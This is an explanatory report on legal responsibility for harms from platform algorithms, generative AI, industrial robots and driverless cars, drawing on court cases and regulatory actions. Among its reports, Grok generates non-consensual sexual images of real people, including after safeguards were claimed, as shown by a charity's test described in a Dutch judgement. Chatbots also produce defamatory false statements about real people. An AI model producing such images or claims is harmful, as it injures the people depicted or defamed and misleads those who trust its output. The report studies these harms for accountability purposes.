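In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man murdered in a 2017 nightclub attack in Istanbul sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding the terrorist group Islamic State. They said the companies knew the group was recruiting on their services and did too little about it, and that the companies' algorithms recommended its posts. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim without relying on Section 230. It reasoned that the companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else, that the algorithms matched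 all kinds of content with likely viewers, and that the family had not shown that the companies consciously took part in the attack.

*M.P. v. Meta* arose from the 2015 murder of nine black worshippers at a church in Charleston, South Carolina. The murdered pastor's daughter alleged that Facebook had steered the white supremacist gunman towards extremist material. In February 2025 a federal appeals court dismissed her case under Section 230, comparing Facebook's algorithm to an editor who decides what goes on the front page. The court added that she would have lost anyway because her complaint did not say how long the gunman had spent on Facebook or how it had radicalised him, according to Goldman's *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*. The Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal that October (South Carolina Public Radio, 2025).

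The most detailed test was *Patterson v. Meta*, which followed a gunman's killing of ten black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022. Survivors and relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit and others, alleging that the companies' products had addicted him and fed him racist material to keep him watching. A trial judge let the case proceed, but the Appellate Division, Fourth Department, stopped it in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The appeals court described the companies' position as "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose", because Section 230 protects a platform if the posts it recommends remain other people's speech, and the First Amendment protects it if recommending them is its own speech.

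New York's highest court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three on 23 November 2026, but gave a different reason for Meta, Google and Reddit. It held that the killings were too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of how those companies had designed their platforms. The claims against Discord, Twitch, Amazon and 4chan failed because the complaints did not identify their addictive features. The three dissenters thought the families had alleged enough to continue, and pointed out that the gunman had called himself an online "addict" in his diary (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*).

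A footnote limits the ruling to cases where addictive features harmed the attacker rather than directly harming the claimants. Judge Caitlin Halligan, whose vote decided the case, had "little doubt" that a young user could bring a claim over damage to his own mental health (Goldman, 2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). So people shot by a user probably cannot sue in New York over these features, even though a teenager who becomes ill from compulsive use may be able to.

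Halligan's worry was reasonable. Huge numbers of people use the same feeds without hurting anyone, and a rule based on correlation could make platforms liable for almost any crime by a heavy user. But the families were asking only to proceed to discovery, where both sides exchange evidence. The companies hold the records of what the gunman saw and for how long, and it is very hard to plead a convincing chain of causes without those records.

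Section 230 has become a less secure defense for platforms. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a mother sue TikTok after its algorithm showed her daughter a "Blackout Challenge" video and the girl died attempting it. Massachusetts's highest court has held, in an opinion reproduced in *Appendix to Extension Application* (2026), that the law does not block the state's claims that Meta built its platform to make children use it compulsively. The Knight Institute, a free speech group, suggested a compromise in its brief for the Buffalo case, *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Platforms would keep their immunity for recommending content unless they contributed to its illegality by more than amplifying it, but would have none for design decisions that cause harm in other ways. This line seems workable, though it would not have helped the Buffalo families, who lost on causation.

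A Kenyan case may avoid some of these problems. In 2021, during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, posts on Facebook named Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, and accused him of crimes. His son Abrham reported the posts, but gunmen killed the professor outside his home that November. Abrham Meareg, another Ethiopian and a Kenyan legal group sued Meta in Nairobi, where contractors had moderated posts from the region. They want a fund of more than $1.5 billion for victims, an apology, and changes to Facebook's algorithm.

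Kenya has no equivalent of Section 230, and its constitution lets people assert rights such as the right to life against private companies. In April 2025 the High Court rejected Meta's objection that Kenyan courts had no power over the company and ruled that it could hear the case, but it did not decide whether Meta was responsible. The claimants still have to connect the posts to the murder, but their evidence is more direct than in Buffalo, because the posts identified the victim and his son had warned Facebook about them.

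### Sexual images made with Grok

A company has a weaker claim that a picture came from somebody else when its own AI model made it. During a 2023 hearing on Section 230, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect text an AI generates. A company can reply that the user supplied the original photograph and the request.

The lawsuits over Grok will test this. Besides the claims by Ashley St. Clair and the four Californian plaintiffs, they include a proposed class action against xAI, which the law firm Lieff Cabraser filed in March 2026 for three people whose childhood photographs a man had turned into sexual images and videos. He allegedly used another company's app, which ran on xAI's model, and traded the results online. The victims will be notified whenever the images turn up in a criminal case. They are suing under Californian law and federal laws on trafficking and child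 sexual exploitation. One of the federal laws, Masha's Law, lets victims claim $150,000 each without proving how much they lost.

The firm later added two plaintiffs, one of whom alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 images from a photograph of her at age eleven. It also added a second defendant, Stability AI, whose models other developers allegedly used to build "nudify" apps, according to Lieff Cabraser. No court has yet tested these allegations. Even if the claimants win, an injunction would be less effective against Stability AI than against xAI. Grok runs on servers xAI controls, but Stability AI published its models for anyone to download, and a court order cannot recall the copies people already have.

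A Dutch judge has ordered xAI to stop Grok from generating sexual abuse content. Offlimits, a charity that fights online sexual abuse, sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch court orders X Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content* (2026). It served its claim on 24 February 2026, and the court ruled 30 days later.

Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) cites one campaign group's estimate that users had made three million sexualised images with Grok in eleven days. xAI then added safeguards, and in March its lawyers categorically denied that Grok could still make intimate images of real people without their consent. Within days, according to the judgement, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a man into a video of him undressing, and Grok did not check whether he had agreed.

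xAI argued that its users make the pictures and Grok is only their tool. The judge answered that this did not matter for an injunction. xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is also liable for them. This reasoning could help many bystanders, because blame is often the hardest thing to prove. Nor did Offlimits have to name a single victim, as it probably would have in a US federal court. Dutch law let it sue in the public interest, partly because it was not asking for damages.

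The order bans xAI from producing or distributing images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. Neither the US company behind X nor the Irish company that runs it in Europe may offer Grok on X as long as Grok keeps undressing people who live in the Netherlands. The judge did not limit that ban to Dutch territory. Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. A company that ignored the order would reach that limit after 100 days, so the penalty might not deter a firm with Musk's resources.

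Offlimits (2026) argues that Grok must stop undressing people everywhere because it does not check where they live. That may be the only safe way to comply with the ban on undressing people, but the ban covers only those living in the Netherlands, so a victim in Belgium would need to bring her own case.

### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

Most victims also want existing images removed. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly carry users' posts have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The person depicted does not need an account. She or her representative signs a request that identifies the image, states in good faith that she did not consent, and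 gives contact details.

If the platform ignores her, she cannot sue it under the Act, because only the Federal Trade Commission can enforce the deadline. The duty also does little to prevent further images. An altered version may not count as an identical copy, and a chatbot that makes an image for one user without displaying it to others probably falls outside the rule.

Free speech groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation object that the 48-hour limit will lead platforms to delete lawful posts. A moderator often cannot tell from a picture whether somebody consented. The platform risks a fine if it wrongly refuses a request but almost nothing if it wrongly grants one, because the Act protects removals made in good faith. The Act gives the person who posted the image no right to object and contains no penalty for false requests. A politician could use the Act to get an embarrassing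 but genuine photograph removed, and Trump told Congress in 2025 that he planned to use the law for himself.

Some evidence supports this concern. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with 48% of the removals of nudity and sexual content that it reviewed. In one case, an artistic photograph complied with Meta's rules, but getting it back on Facebook took about three months. People chose to contest these removals, so they are not typical, but platforms do make such mistakes even without a deadline.

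The best reply is that wrongly removing a photograph does less harm than leaving a fake nude online, because a platform can restore the photograph but nobody can recall the fake once strangers have saved it. The Act also covers a narrow kind of image that seldom contributes much to public debate. This argument is persuasive for a short removal but much less so for a permanent one, as SIN's years without its pages suggest. Under a sensible rule, the platform would hide the image immediately, tell the person who posted it, and have a human restore it if the request turns out to be false. US copyright law already lets people object to a removal and penalises those who knowingly make false claims. The DSA offers similar protection by giving people a right to reasons and an appeal.

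### False statements by chatbots

AI models also generate false claims about people. A person who sues for defamation in the United States must generally show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about her to someone else, was at fault, and harmed her reputation. Public figures must meet a stricter test, called actual malice, by proving that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it was true.

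In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. The chatbot replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with the case. The journalist soon realised the answer was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI.

A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* in May 2025, for several independent reasons. ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could not open the document, and OpenAI told users that the program made mistakes, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it acted with actual malice. He had also suffered no loss, because the only person who read the claim did not believe it.

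The ruling leaves room for stronger cases. Warnings are less convincing when a company presents its answers as useful summaries to people who have no reason to check them, as in *Wolf River v. Google*. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that the AI summary above Google's search results falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. He had sued other solar businesses. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after reading this, and it is seeking at least $110 million. The case had not reached trial by the end of 2025.

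If Wolf River can prove those cancellations, it will have the evidence of harm that Walters lacked. It also argues that it is not a public figure, in which case it would only have to show that Google was negligent. Google can respond that every system that summarises the web makes some mistakes. That defence is fair for a first mistake, but weak if the company keeps repeating a claim after the victim has reported it. Anyone who finds a false AI statement about themselves should therefore save a copy, report it in writing and check later whether it still appears.

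Getting a US judge to ban a statement before trial is difficult, because the First Amendment strongly disfavours such orders. German courts are more willing to grant them. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg barred xAI from repeating Grok's false claim that the campaign group Campact lives on taxpayers' money. The order covers only that claim, so Campact would have to return to court if Grok produced a different false claim.

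## Who can stop a dangerous machine at work or on the road?

A worker beside a factory robot can often stop it within a second by hitting a red button, without having to prove anything or ask permission first. A pedestrian in front of a driverless car has no such button and depends on the company or officials to stop it.

### The red button

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, covers most machines except hand-held ones and those where stopping would not reduce the risk. According to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the 2015 edition, a single human action must trigger the stop. The stop function must work at all times and override the machine's other functions. The machine stays stopped until someone resets the button, and the reset itself must not restart the machine.

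ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, requires an emergency stop at each station from which a person can move the robot. When someone has to stand near a moving arm, for example to program it, the standard limits the arm to 250 millimetres a second and requires the worker to hold a three-position switch. The robot moves only while she keeps the switch in the middle position, so it stops if she lets go or clenches her fist in panic.

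Emergency stops have serious limits. ISO (1996), an earlier edition of the emergency stop standard, described the function as a backup and not a substitute for guards. A machine arm moving at two metres a second covers a metre in the half-second a person might need to react, and someone it has already pinned may not be able to reach the button. Leuze's *E-Stop*, a manufacturer's guide, explains that an emergency stop halts dangerous movement but doesn't necessarily cut off the electricity.

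US lockout rules apply to anyone who services a machine that could start unexpectedly. The worker must shut it down, disconnect it from its energy sources, put a personal lock on the disconnect switch, release stored energy such as compressed air, and check that the machine is de-energized. Pressing the stop button does not count as disconnecting it. Normally only the person who fitted the lock may remove it, so the person in danger controls when the machine can restart.

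### Two deaths in Michigan

In January 1979, an automated storage system at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, killed Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker. The system was not retrieving parts properly, so he climbed into the storage rack to get them himself. A one-ton carrier struck him in the head, and his colleagues found him about half an hour later. His family sued the system's manufacturer, Litton Industries, arguing that the system lacked adequate safeguards. A jury awarded them $10 million in 1983.

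Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died in July 2015 at a car parts plant in Ionia, Michigan. She was working in one section of a production line when a robot from the next section entered and crushed her head. In 2017 her husband sued five companies connected with the robots and the line. He alleged that the robot should never have been able to enter her section and that one or more safety systems had failed.

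Both families sued companies that supplied the equipment, because workers' compensation usually prevents lawsuits against the employer. In exchange, an injured worker gets medical care and part of her lost wages without having to prove that anyone was careless. Michigan makes an exception if the employer intended the injury or knew it was certain to happen, which is very hard to prove.

Workers' compensation helps many workers because it pays even when an accident was nobody's fault. But the payments don't cover pain, and they can be far smaller than a jury's award. If the machine was defective, an injured worker may be able to recover the difference by suing its maker. This works less well if the employer caused the accident by removing a fence or skipping a lockout. In some states, a jury can assign part of the blame to the employer, which reduces what the maker owes even though the employer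 pays nothing extra.

### Machines that keep learning

A safety inspector can test a conventional robot before a factory buys it and expect it to behave the same way later, but that is less certain if the software keeps learning. From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require an independent body to assess safety components whose behaviour changes through machine learning, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. One example would be a camera system that learns to recognise people and slows a robot when they approach. The requirement also covers machines with such systems built in.

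The regulation allows these machines to change, but their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and area of movement, and it must always be possible to correct them. They must also be able to record data about safety decisions made by software and keep it for a year. The data could help explain an accident, but the regulation provides it for national authorities checking compliance and doesn't give injured workers a right to see it.

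Older machines will remain in use for years. TÜV Nord's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that those sold up to 19 January 2027 only have to meet the previous directive. A manufacturer might also argue that a model it trained and then froze does not change its own behaviour, although such a model can make equally dangerous mistakes.

### Refusing to go near it

A worker who thinks a machine is about to hurt someone may want to refuse the job. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, protects a refusal only if it meets all four conditions in OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*:

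- The worker has asked the employer to remove the danger, where possible, and the employer has not done so.
- She genuinely believes that the danger is imminent.
- The risk that someone will die or be badly hurt is real enough that a reasonable person would see it too.
- The danger is too urgent to wait for an inspection or other normal enforcement.

A worker who refuses to work near a dangerous machine should stay at the workplace until her employer orders her to leave. If the employer punishes her for refusing, she has 30 days to complain to OSHA. She cannot sue under the federal safety law herself, so she depends on the government to take up her case.

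The US Supreme Court upheld this right in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). At a Whirlpool factory in Ohio, a wire screen protected people from appliance parts falling from overhead conveyors. A maintenance worker fell through the screen and died. Less than two weeks later, two colleagues refused to step onto the screen. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and reprimanded them. The Court unanimously held that employers may not punish workers for such a refusal, though it did not require employers to pay workers who refuse.

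These conditions fit a loose guard or a robot that has just swung toward someone, but they fit badly when a machine makes a rare, unpredictable mistake or when software sets a pace that slowly injures workers' backs. Workers who refuse together may have better protection, because US labour law protects joint action over working conditions, with or without a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied that law in favour of seven machinists who had walked out of a freezing workshop.

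A refusal also leaves the machine running if somebody else agrees to do the job. OSHA's inspectors cannot close a production line on their own authority. Fluegel explains in *The Right of an Employee Under OSHA to Refuse to Work* that the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court to halt conditions that pose an imminent danger. In most of Australia, by contrast, a trained health and safety representative elected by the workers can tell colleagues to stop work that exposes them to a serious and immediate risk. British employees can themselves take an employer to a tribunal if it punishes them for leaving a workplace because they reasonably believed the danger was serious and imminent.

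### The German works council's veto

German workers can sometimes block a system before it starts. In private companies with at least five permanent employees, staff can elect a works council to represent them. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intended. An employer would therefore normally need the council's agreement to introduce a warehouse robot that records how quickly each person works.

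If the employer introduces the system anyway, the council can ask a labour court to stop it, including by an interim order. The council does not have to show that the system has harmed anyone. But it cannot block the system indefinitely, because if the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides.

The veto also depends on whether the employer can monitor people through the technology. In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a medical device company from letting staff use ChatGPT, because employees used their own accounts in a web browser and the company could not see what they did. The veto would not cover a dangerous machine that records nothing about its operators, although councils also have a say in how employers apply accident prevention rules. Many German workers have no council because nobody at their company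 has elected one.

### Dockworkers and automated cranes

American dockworkers gained a say over automation by striking. In October 2024, members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) stopped work for three days at East and Gulf Coast ports. Their new contract with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents employers and shipping lines, runs until 30 September 2030. According to Supply Chain Dive (2025), the union represents about 85,000 workers, and nearly 99% of those who voted approved the contract.

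The contract that USMX published bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes and the use of AI for clerical work. Other new technology has to go through a procedure before the employer buys it:

1. The employer notifies the union and describes the technology, its effects and the staff it will need.
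2. The local parties have 120 days to negotiate.
3. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the remaining issues.
4. If the committee fails too, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator's decision is final.

The union can therefore delay most new equipment for about six months, plus the length of the arbitration, but it cannot block the equipment permanently. After installation, the union can demand an audit by a jointly chosen outsider. An employer that has broken the rules must pay $10,000 a day into a local fund for workers. If the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour, which is a strong threat at a port because a single idle ship can cost far more than the penalty.

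An agreement binds only its parties, as the union found in Virginia. The union alleged that the operator of a Norfolk terminal had installed automated cranes without consulting it, and sued the Virginia Port Authority for interfering with the contract. The authority replied that the operator was the employer. A federal judge dismissed the case, but the union can file it again, according to World Port Development's *Lawsuit against Virginia Port over automation brought by longshore union dismissed* (2026).

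On the West Coast, a different union's contract forbids it to interfere with labour-saving technology and explicitly allows robotic terminals, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*. Yet Journal of Commerce (2026) reports that union pressure has greatly slowed automation at Los Angeles and Long Beach. Political influence over the port authorities seems to matter at least as much there as the contract's wording.

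The dockworkers were mainly defending jobs, so their rules are a poor guide to which machines are dangerous. The union could oppose a crane that would prevent injuries, or accept a risky one that needs plenty of staff. Lorry drivers and people who live near the port have no part in the procedure.

### How California stopped Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a woman into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran her over before it stopped. Its software failed to detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her and reaching 7 miles an hour.

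The next day, Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video the officials saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the taxi had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash.

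The DMV said it suspended Cruise's permit because the cars might be unable to respond safely when a pedestrian was involved in a crash, and because the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension took effect immediately, and police could impound any car that Cruise kept running under the suspended permit. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the request would not lift the suspension.

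Cruise had also misled the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Staff tried to show NHTSA the full video, but technical problems kept the dragging from appearing, and they sent the video later that day. But Cruise's written report left out the dragging, and another report ten days after the crash did not correct the omission. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). NHTSA fined it another $1.5 million.

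Fortune (2024) reported that the company lost most of its leadership and about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. The injured woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million.

This was fast compared with the court cases over benefits, and she did not have to start the process herself. But the DMV could only judge the crash once it knew what had happened, and the company held the recording. Treating misrepresentation as a separate ground for suspension gives companies a reason to hand over such evidence even when it makes them look bad.

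Before the crash, San Francisco had asked California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, to impose safety requirements before expanding the service, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). In August 2023 the commission instead let Cruise and its competitor Waymo offer paid rides throughout the city at any hour. The city could object but had no power to withdraw either company's permit.

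### Clearing a street

In 2023, some San Francisco activists stopped driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which disrupted the software. This worked as an emergency stop, but they had no legal right to do it, and a stationary car can also be dangerous. It may block an ambulance or leave its passengers in the path of traffic. During a power cut in the city in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at junctions where the traffic lights had failed, and the company suspended its service.

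Emergency crews therefore often need a car moved. Under rules that California adopted in April 2026, companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also electronically order a fleet to leave or avoid an area, and the cars have two minutes to comply, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. CDLLife reports that the company must also provide access to the car's manual override, which should help when a car is already blocking the road.

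The rules also let police send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. Before this change, in September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn, but there was no driver to ticket, so they could only report it to the company. A notice does not take the car off the road, but a series of them could help the DMV spot a pattern.

The DMV can now also limit a company's fleet size and where, how fast and in what weather its cars may drive. In November 2026 it barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymos had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions in the construction area (Paoletto, 2026, *California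 bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving lasts until the company corrects the problems, and its cars can keep using other roads. Although the order covers only California, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused freeway trips everywhere it offered them. Unlike the Cruise suspension, this order came before anyone was injured. Road workers, who might have been the first victims, did not have to complain or prove anything.

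### What cities can do

Cities generally have less power than states. San Diego's council called for more safeguards in September 2026, after driverless taxis obstructed emergency crews (Trevellyan, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, 2026). Local transport officials again demanded local control in November, after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026). In San Francisco, a member of the city's governing board proposed fining companies whose cars obstruct emergency work (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026).

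Minneapolis considered going further by requiring a paid human safety monitor in each driverless taxi. The council was due to hold its final vote on 1 October 2026. The mayor had criticised the plan and could veto it, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). A monitor might stop a car that has made an obvious mistake, but paying one could also make the service pointless.

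Texas bars its cities from regulating driverless cars. In autumn 2025, the Austin school district recorded Waymos illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children. It asked the company to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off pupils. Waymo refused, and the district had no power to stop the cars itself. The company recalled its software that December, after NHTSA opened an investigation.

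Statewide rules make sense for the vehicles themselves, because a car may cross several cities in one trip and a council could ban a safe service to protect local taxi drivers. These are weaker reasons to deny a city control over one street during a parade or outside a school at closing time, when local officials know the danger best.

| Who | What they can stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Worker beside a machine | That machine, immediately | Must reach the button in time; someone may restart it |
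| Maintenance worker with a lock | That machine, until she removes the lock | Only during servicing |
| US worker who refuses a task | Her own exposure to the danger | Must meet OSHA's four conditions; the machine may keep running |
| US Secretary of Labor | Work that poses an imminent danger | Needs a court order |
| German works council | Monitoring technology introduced without its agreement | A conciliation board can overrule it |
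| ILA dockworkers' union | Fully automated terminals; other technology only temporarily | An arbitrator can approve other technology; the contract ends in 2030 |
| California emergency officials | Driverless traffic in a particular area | Temporary |
| California DMV | A whole fleet, or some of its driving | Often needs evidence from the company |
| Austin school district | Nothing | Can only ask the company or complain |
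| Pedestrian | Nothing | Can complain, or sue after an injury |

### The safety case for automation

Stopping a machine can also lead to deaths if people then do the job less safely. The best evidence for driverless cars comes from Waymo. In a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared its cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused a suspected serious injury or death. If these figures are roughly right, replacing the cars with human drivers would injure more of the bystanders that a ban is meant to protect.

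Waymo employees carried out the study, and human crash rates are hard to estimate because people don't report every accident. But differences this large are unlikely to come from gaps in reporting alone. The study covered too few miles for a useful comparison of deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about 0.7 deaths over the same distance. The study also covered ordinary streets, not freeways, and is weak evidence about other companies' software.

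Rania Gihleb and colleagues found in 2022 that US areas with a larger increase in industrial robots had a larger fall in workplace injuries. Robots can take over lifting, welding and other dangerous jobs. They also kill few people directly. A study of US records found 41 robot-related deaths at work from 1992 to 2017. But automation can make the remaining human work harder. The news organisation Reveal found that between 2016 and 2019, serious injuries were about 50% more common at Amazon warehouses with robots than at those without, apparently because people had to work faster to keep up.

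A good average safety record therefore supports keeping a system running, but it does not excuse a specific fault. The freeway order was consistent with this because it let Waymo's cars keep driving on the streets where the evidence for them is strongest. The Cruise suspension was broader, but the fault could have appeared on any street with pedestrians. The DMV also could not rely on Cruise's safety record once it knew that the company had left the worst part of a crash out of its account.

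## Who has to pay for the harm?

Someone hit by a dangerous car still has hospital bills after the car is taken off the road. To recover the money, she has to sue somebody who is legally responsible and can afford to pay. Depending on the country, she may be able to claim for negligence, for a defective product, or under a stricter rule for abnormally dangerous activities.

### What an injured outsider has to prove

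In a negligence claim, she must show that the defendant owed her a duty to take care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her injury. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the US judge Learned Hand suggested a test for carelessness. A person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent, or

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. Suppose a driverless taxi company could spend $500,000 on sensors that detect a person under a car. If the sensors would remove a 10% chance of an $8 million injury, they are worth $800,000, and leaving them out is careless.

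A claimant doesn't always need to identify the precaution a company failed to take, which is hard to do when the company holds the software. The law professor Anat Lior argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone.

Under product liability law in most US states, a company that sells a defective product has to pay for the injuries it causes, even if the company took every reasonable precaution. A few states, including Virginia and North Carolina, never adopted this rule. The defect can be a manufacturing mistake, a dangerous design or an inadequate warning. Copies of a program are normally identical, so claims about software usually concern its design or warnings. To prove a design defect, claimants often have to show that a safer design was feasible, which makes these cases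 resemble negligence cases.

The strictest rule covers activities that stay dangerous however carefully people do them, such as blasting rock. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many US judges follow, sets two conditions. The activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be a common activity. No court appears to have applied this rule to AI. The rule is narrower in England, where it protects land but does not cover personal injury. Australia's highest court merged it into negligence law in 1994.

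| Claim | What a non-user must prove | What she need not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care towards her, carelessness, causation and harm | A defect |
| Product liability | A defect that existed when the product left the company, causation and harm | Carelessness |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | That the activity qualifies, and that its particular danger caused the harm | Carelessness or a defect |

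### How product law came to protect bystanders

American courts first developed strict product liability in cases about buyers and users. In 1965 the American Law Institute took no position on whether strict liability also protected bystanders, because it knew of no case that had applied the rule to one.

In April 1962, Sandra Elmore was driving a nearly new Rambler station wagon near Los Angeles when sparks flew from underneath it. The car swerved across the road and hit an oncoming vehicle. An engineer testified that the drive shaft had probably come loose because of a fault in the metal or its fastenings. Elmore and Anna Waters, whose claim arose from the other vehicle, both sued the manufacturer and the dealer. The trial judge dismissed both cases.

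In *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969), the California Supreme Court held that bystanders can sue both manufacturers and retailers under strict product liability. The court thought that bystanders should, if anything, get more protection than customers, because a customer can inspect a car and choose a reputable maker, but the driver of an oncoming car can do neither. An Arizona court noted in *Caruth v. Mariani* that every state with strict product liability had extended it to bystanders when its courts were asked to.

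### Two people beside a road in Florida

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He had pressed the accelerator, overriding the system's 45 mph limit, and was travelling at 62 mph when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, killing her and badly injuring him. According to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not brake for them or sound an alert.

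Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. They argued that Autopilot's design was defective because drivers could turn it on outside the highways it was intended for according to Tesla's manual. They also argued that it checked a driver's attention poorly, by sensing pressure on the steering wheel. In three months, McGee's car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again.

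Under Florida law, a design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. The first test is odd for a bystander, since it depends on what customers expect of a product she never bought, but it helped the claimants suing Tesla because they could use the company's marketing to drivers as evidence. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing and misrepresentation claims but let the design and warning claims go to a jury. The warning claim survived partly because drivers might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*).

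In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and McGee 67%. Insurance Journal (2026) gives Tesla's share of each award, and the full losses can be calculated from those shares.

| | Full loss | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | About $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | About $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total compensation | About $129 million | $42.6 million |
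| Punitive damages, against Tesla only | | $200 million |
| Total owed by Tesla | | About $243 million |

Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, not to compensate. Without them, the claimants would have received only a third of their loss from Tesla. McGee, the driver, had already settled with the claimants. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the damages, so if a driver can't afford his share, the victim bears the unpaid part.

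It mattered that the victims were outside the car. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in crashes involving Autopilot have been the drivers. In most states, a driver who was 67% responsible would recover nothing.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce Tesla's bill to about $170 million. The appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

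Business groups also want the verdict reversed. Their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented this crash, and that automatic braking for objects outside the lane could make cars stop for imaginary hazards. It also argues that if a company must pay for leaving out features that competitors also lack, it may choose not to offer driver assistance at all.

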